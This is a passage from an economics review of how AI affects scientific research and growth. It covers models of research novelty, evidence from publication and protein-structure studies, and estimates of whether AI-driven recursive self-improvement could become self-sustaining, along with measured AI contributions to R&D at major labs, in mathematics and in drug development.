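Gans's payoffs imply that the retreat can happen at any research cost, though he claims that it disappears when research is expensive. If AI's range falls just short of the distance a scientist would otherwise choose, a very small step back removes all the doubt. Gans also finds that a planner who cared about future research would wait for more capable AI before retreating, so here too private choices can be too cautious for a time.

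The two models produce opposite orders mainly because they assume different things about weak AI. Bazzichi and his co-authors assume that even a little automation makes distant ideas relatively easier to combine, while Gans assumes that AI helps only close to existing knowledge until its range becomes large. Ambition does not fall again at the end of Gans's model because his scientists have no monopoly to lose. Both effects could occur at once, since Bazzichi's model measures AI by the share of tasks it does and Gans's by the range over which it is reliable.

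These results concern AI that helps people use discoveries. In another version of the paper, Gans also considers AI that scientists use in their own research, and finds that it encourages them to fill gaps in established fields.

In *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), Gans finds that AI with a very wide range can slow growth by drawing researchers so far from existing knowledge that knowledge becomes thinly spread. Bazzichi and his co-authors leave out this effect, which is one reason their model favours more novel research.

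### What scientists study when they use AI

The broadest evidence on scientists' choices comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The study, later updated for publication in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

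To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space, then calculated how widely batches of papers were spread. A typical batch of AI papers was spread 4.63 percent less widely than a typical batch of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 smaller fields.

The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed, since AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. Most of the data predates today's language models, although early results from the newer period look similar. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. For example, productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, though the gap in output remained among scientists with similar early careers.

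The concentration seems to come mainly from the availability of data. AI papers clustered where data was plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made little difference. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests many groups were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

AI may therefore have the opposite effect when it supplies missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chain of amino acids. Working out a structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, DeepMind began releasing predicted structures for free.

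Hill and Stein tracked research on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Laboratories had already solved the structures of about 8 percent of the proteins in the wider set they drew from, so AlphaFold2 added little about those, but it provided the first structures for the rest. Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers about each group changed after AlphaFold2's release, excluding papers that mainly reported a structure. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the others, and the relative increase reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

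Citations support the view that AlphaFold2 caused this shift. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely than papers on solved ones to cite the main AlphaFold publications. But research on unsolved proteins grew from a low base. Before the release, a solved protein had attracted at least nine times as many papers on average as an unsolved one, and solved proteins still received more papers each afterwards.

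AlphaFold2 seems to have had a different effect on laboratory experiments. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each structure AlphaFold2 could predict with confidence. When it could predict the whole structure, new experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64 percent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and their structures tended to be close to known ones. Structures with entirely new folds became less common.

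These findings are compatible with Hill and Stein's, because the two studies measure different kinds of work. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can use a predicted structure to study an unfamiliar protein. A laboratory that determines structures has less reason to produce a first structure if AlphaFold2 has already predicted most of it. It can gain more by studying how a known protein changes shape or binds to a drug. Mohnen and Gans point out that this shift could weaken future AI systems, which will learn from the structures that laboratories produce now.

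### Whether AI helps most with distant ideas

The model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* depends on AI being especially helpful for combining distant ideas, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI as a tool tends to combine existing knowledge in more novel ways but is less strongly linked to the introduction of new terms. Research in which scientists adapt AI to their own needs is most strongly linked to new terms. These are correlations, and the scientists who adapt AI may have been more inventive to begin with.

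AI systems that propose research have mostly stayed close to existing work. *TasteVal* (2026) classified 540 machine-learning experiments proposed by 18 AI models. Some combined published methods or changed part of one, but none contained an entirely new component. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI developed ideas from sets of five papers. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas contained a research question absent from those papers, and most of the novelty was in the methods.

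The model requires only new combinations, which can still be valuable. AI has also solved many long-standing problems in mathematics, so it can produce much more than minor variations. But people had posed those problems, and choosing worthwhile new questions may be harder for AI than answering existing ones.

### The missing evidence on profits

None of these studies tests whether fear of replacement makes firms less ambitious. The scientists in Hao and colleagues' data mostly compete for publications, citations and jobs, and few could expect a monopoly from a discovery. They might choose data-rich topics because AI makes it easier to publish on them, even if nobody could replace their work.

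Hill and Stein also count tests of whether possible drugs bind to proteins, a measure closer to commercial research. They found no increase in these tests for previously unsolved proteins, although the estimate is imprecise and drug companies often keep such tests private. They suggest this is because researchers need to understand what a protein does in a disease before they try to develop a drug for it. That would slow drug research even if every successful drug had a secure monopoly.

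*Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study of drug companies by Lou and Wu, which found that AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty. This too is evidence about what AI can do, since a company might choose such drugs even if it weren't worried about rivals. A direct test would measure the distance between the ideas that firms combine, perhaps using patent citations, and track how that distance changes in industries where AI has shortened product lives by different amounts. It would also need to check whether bold inventions lead to their own replacement sooner than modest ones.

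## Whether new ideas come more slowly than AI adds research effort

Even if firms keep paying for research, growth depends on how much each extra unit of research effort improves technology. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, growth slows even with many AI researchers. Economists have measured this effect for single products and whole economies, and more recently have tried to measure it for AI research, where it helps determine whether AI could keep speeding up its own development.

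### Growth per researcher

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage, which gives the number the money could have hired.

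Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, so growth per researcher had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its initial level. Bloom and colleagues also found declines almost everywhere else they looked, in other products and in whole industries and firms.

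Research productivity can fall even when the return to research effort is very high. Over about forty years, chip density doubled some twenty times, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with almost five doublings of density, close to the return of 5 that Davidson and colleagues use for hardware. For research in general they use 0.32. At that return, doubling the effort makes technology only about 25 percent better, whereas a return of 5 makes chips about 32 times as dense.

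At a return of 0.32, technology improves by 2 percent a year only if research effort grows by about 6 percent a year. If AI doubled effective research effort every year, technology would eventually improve by about 25 percent a year, even as ideas kept getting harder to find. This assumes that extra machine researchers are as useful as extra human ones have been.

### Ideas per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. Anything else that slowed growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, would then look like a shortage of ideas.

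Fort and colleagues therefore measured separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period, as did citations from other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

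Older studies instead found fewer patents per dollar, as do Fort and colleagues when they look only at publicly listed companies. But those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Studies of manufacturers have a similar problem, because manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent.

Extra research spending also became more productive within firms. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 percent more on research got about 0.26 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it got 0.48 percent more. At these rates, doubling the research budget would have raised a firm's patents by about 20 percent in the late 1970s and 39 percent in the 2010s. These estimates are correlations, and both still imply diminishing returns.

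Firms whose stock of patents grew faster raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken either. The decline was in the growth common to all firms after accounting for their patents, which was especially low after 2002.

The two studies can be reconciled because they measure research productivity differently. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas and its researchers find 100 new ones a year, so knowledge grows by 10 percent. Later it has 3,000 ideas, and the same number of researchers find 150 a year. Fort and colleagues would record a rise in research productivity because each researcher finds 50 percent more ideas, while Bloom and colleagues would record a fall because growth has dropped to 5 percent. In the idea production function, this happens when φ is between zero and one.

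Fort and colleagues disagree more seriously with Bloom and colleagues about why growth did not rise with research spending. Fort and colleagues attribute this to forces outside the firm that they cannot identify. They mention that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas. If so, the common slowdown would partly reflect weaker benefits from the shared stock of knowledge, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. Patents are also an incomplete measure, since firms keep many ideas secret. But if firms had merely been patenting worse ideas, the link between patents and growth should have weakened.

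Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that research has become more productive, in this case among American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They conclude that the results of research must have become obsolete faster. On their account, research can keep producing more while the economy keeps a smaller share of the gain.

If Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce many more ideas without a matching rise in growth. Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, suggest several things that might keep new ideas from raising growth, and more researchers would not fix any of them. Ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth has meant fewer start-ups, and large firms use political influence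 to protect themselves.

On a more optimistic reading, outside forces held growth down, and the historical figure of 0.32 understates what research can achieve. But doubling it to 0.64 would lower Davidson and colleagues' threshold for explosive growth only from about 13.3 to 12.4 percent automation, because their result depends mainly on hardware.

### When AI research would keep speeding itself up

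AI researchers often measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency roughly tripled every year. Research effort grew about as fast. Each year, leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Each doubling of effort went with about one doubling of efficiency, so the return to research effort was about 1.

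*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR and eight other economists, uses this return to test for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition multiplies three elasticities:

return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). One point is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

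Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index and raises research effort by *x* percent. With a return of 1, algorithms eventually become about *x* percent more efficient. Each percent of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to later models' scores, so the total gain is about 0.065 × *x* points. Acceleration sustains itself only if this gain exceeds the original point, which requires each point to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

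The recent value appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded.

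At 9 percent, the loop gain is about 0.56. A one-point improvement from outside the loop, such as one from a larger training run, would lead to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The feedback would more than double the original improvement and then die out. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

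### How fragile the estimate is

The return to research effort is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The yearly gain in efficiency is the only input that varies in the table.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research effort | Extra research effort needed per point | Loop gain at the recent 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
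| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

All five rates appear in published estimates. The lowest is for small models, and the highest covers every stage of development, including work on a model after its initial training. At the rate in the last row, AI progress would already be speeding itself up. But the return would be lower if research effort has grown faster than the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume. It may have, since AI companies now spend much more on running AI for their own research.

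The evidence for the fourfold productivity gain is weaker still. It comes from engineers' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only about 2 to 4 percent per point. The fourfold figure also relates to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines one model's productivity gain with another's score.

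Making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple total research effort either, because research also uses computing power. Salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of training AI models, by one estimate. If their share of research costs is also a third and the other inputs do not change, total effort rises by a factor of about 1.6, or about 3 percent per point.

The latest models could still be above the threshold, because 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, an average of 9 percent would mean about 17 percent by the end, which is above the threshold.

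They also outline a way to estimate the response without asking engineers. Older data suggest that one point on the index has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI worker. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a fifth, one point adds only 3 to 6 percent. For one point to add 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half. AI companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

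The 0.065-point figure is better measured, but only for computing power. Across past models, training with 1 percent more computing power raised the score by about that much. The calculation assumes that 1 percent better algorithms would have the same effect.

In a later note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 and 15 percent figures are therefore rough.

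The speed of progress would not answer the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback from AI self-improvement with the rate at which research gets harder, using a threshold like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Feedback can pass the threshold before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast even if feedback is below the threshold, for example because human researchers are very productive. The paper also finds that AI companies could pass the threshold together even if none would alone, because they benefit from one another's improvements.

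### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training models. If the supply of computing power stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. But they might also choose better experiments and learn more from each one.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If it is above one, more AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion requires only a return to research effort above one. If it is below one, fixed computing power limits research effort. Growth could then explode only if φ were above one, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

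Data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and employees. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes.

But companies may have bought more computing power because they needed it. Methods that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers have to run some tests at close to full size, and full-size models became much more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of near-full-size experiments a company can afford. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers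 are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used to train its models. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. An error of that size would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

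AI could loosen this bottleneck by getting better at using small experiments to predict what will happen in large models. A fixed ability to do this makes research cheaper, but the ability would have to keep improving to change the condition for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the bottleneck directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

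### Algorithms that need larger models

Computing power may also determine how much a good idea is worth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same performance.

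Most of the tested improvements were minor. Few even doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains would suggest. They made small models about 8 times as efficient, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

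Scale explains much of the difference. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400. The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms.

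Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from buying more chips. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as companies train larger models, even if nobody invents anything. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Activating only part of a Transformer at a time makes it about twice as efficient at any size. Models that do this appear to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

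This undermines the calculation of the 15 percent threshold, which assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. With a fixed number of chips, capability would then stop rising even if AI kept inventing better algorithms.

The evidence for scale dependence also has a gap, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The figure of 350 is therefore a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed published results instead of running experiments, found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little.

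Companies may also have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. University laboratories already do this to some extent. If so, the historical pattern would be a poor guide to what AI could discover with a fixed supply of chips.

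If the best ideas work only at scale, they are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better. Near-full-size experiments would then be harder to replace, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, so the two bottlenecks could reinforce each other.

### When easy improvements run out

In July 2026, METR published a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then cannot reach any higher.

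The result comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might do better. Still, the result suggests that running more copies of the same AI is a poor substitute for using a more capable one, which fits the argument of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Even a loop gain above one might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve limit further gains.

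Data could also limit progress. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data. Removing bad text from a dataset helps only once, but AI may be able to create new practice tasks for later models, so gains from better data could continue.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in most of the economy. To improve algorithms, AI must be good at tasks such as writing code and running experiments, where a computer can often check the result. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills *narrow* capabilities. *Broad* capabilities, which raise economic output, include skill at many messy tasks that have no quick test of success.

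The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so progress in algorithms could speed up while progress in broad capabilities slows down. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly flow of improvements by 1.2 percent, which is enough for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Suppose also that the response of broad capabilities to better algorithms shrinks by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in efficiency, perhaps for lack of suitable data. The combined effect is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, and because this is below one, progress in broad capabilities would slow down.

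Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Mathematics, software and the parts of chemistry that researchers can simulate might advance extremely fast while other work changed slowly. The gap between what AI can do and what it adds to output is already wide. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The narrow gains could still spread to other work, for example if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

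Revenue connects the two kinds of capability because it helps pay for chips. The 15 percent threshold is based on fixed computing power, but AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. By bringing in revenue, better models can lead to more experiments and larger training runs even when the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. An AI that improved mainly at optimising its own training would give customers little new to buy, so the companies would depend on investors to keep adding chips.

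## Whether AI has sped research up so far

How far AI can improve itself depends on how much it already adds to research. AI companies have published many figures on this since the summer of 2026. Most of the apparent contradictions between them arise because some figures measure how well AI does individual tasks, others how much of the work it does, and others how fast the research advances. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the research.

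### What AI does inside the laboratories

The best figures on individual tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's researchers hand work to agents, AI systems that carry out a job in many steps. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

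The time saved does not rise in proportion to the success rate. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. A researcher who gives it to an agent spends 45 minutes explaining it and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 percent, the researcher saves nothing. At 46 percent, the task takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average, and at 79 percent it takes less than an hour and a half.

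Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate understates progress if they try harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to hand over only the tasks that suit an agent. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that the agents did very little high-level planning.

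By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report that had risen to $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These figures measure research inputs, so they cannot show how much output has increased.

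Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of its work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how much of it AI did. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

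The jump from 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts in full once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so a modest improvement can move many tasks into the leading category at once. Claude also rated its own role, so any bias in its ratings would affect the result.

OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent are more alike than they look. If researchers give agents half of their tasks and the agents complete 46 percent of those, the agents have done 23 percent of all tasks.

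### Why more AI work may not mean faster progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

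This could be true even if AI did as much of the work at Google as at Anthropic. If AI did 26 percent of a laboratory's work without supervision, the staff could get through 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). But if salaries are a third of research costs and the laboratory gets no extra computing power, total research effort rises by only about 11 percent. A change that small could easily fail to show up in an index of capability.

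AI can also be essential to steady progress, because a laboratory needs ever more research effort to maintain its pace. If AI supplies the extra effort that once came from hiring, the index keeps rising at its old rate instead of slowing down.

That may explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, which The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The index could also stay steady despite more frequent releases if each release were a smaller step. The pace could also have changed since October, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of that than a measured index.

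### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

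The estimate depends heavily on which models are included and what shape of curve is fitted to their scores. The last row of the table comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that refits METR's graph. The refit assumes that scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and rose faster afterwards.

| Data and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
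|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.63 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

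METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this guess implies that it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

By a rough estimate, AI would have to make the staff between four and five times as productive to raise the pace from 1.2 to 2. That increase takes about 1.7 times the research effort if pace rises in proportion to effort, and the estimate again assumes that salaries are a third of costs. Anthropic's engineers have reported roughly fourfold gains, but such reports are unreliable. In May, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people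 find these gains hard to judge.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

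Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. The company meets it if capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" it.

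In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter for a company's policy, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

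OpenAI's data are possible evidence against a large speedup. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, it should have had a large effect at the other. The November report shows that code per contributor at OpenAI has risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off, as we would expect if computing power limited the number of experiments. But research could still have sped up if AI helped researchers learn more from each experiment by helping them choose and analyse it.

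METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the higher rate after October 2025 could come from a single step up, and we would need a longer record to tell whether the pace is still rising.

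### Epoch AI's index and its test on real work

Epoch AI's public index of capabilities, which covers models from every company, shows a smaller change. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's line for Anthropic's models, which uses Anthropic's own version of the index, rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025.

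The newest models beat Epoch's trend. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable soon afterwards, so the high score was not unique to one company.

Two models above the line are still too few to establish a new trend, and AI research is only one possible cause. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored above the company's trend, and the company attributed the result to more computing power and organizational investment.

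Higher scores may also add less to research than they seem to. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two have nearly the same score on the index.

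The models did best on a well-defined job, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They had trouble identifying the most important findings and rated their own output above better work by people. A laboratory running thousands of these agents would still need people to decide which results to pursue.

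This kind of judgment may be improving. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to choose the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project someone has already set up is easier than choosing the project. The Epoch test suggests that AI is still weak at the larger decisions, though it covers only one organization's work.

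### Mathematics

The clearest acceleration is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

A rate of 32 in six months is sixteen times that record. Under the main assumptions of Benjamin Jones's formula for the effect of AI on research, a sixteenfold speed-up requires AI to take over more than 60 percent of the tasks that people do. Pure mathematics is one of the few fields where this is plausible.

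Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI therefore did not get these results simply by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

Still, the pace of solving famous problems can differ from the pace of mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians built up this list over many decades, and at the recent rate AI would solve the remaining 68 problems in about a year. After that, the rate would depend on how quickly people or machines found new questions worth asking. Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can build on it, unless AI does that as well. The count therefore shows an enormous rise in the ability to answer existing questions, which could lead to a lasting acceleration or to a short burst that ends when the backlog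 is gone.

### Medicine and laboratory science

Drug development is much slower to change. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that usually comes before a company applies for approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients outside trials may not get the drug until 2029 or 2030.

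Most of the remaining time goes to treating and observing patients, which faster thinking cannot shorten much. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total by a third, from twelve years to eight.

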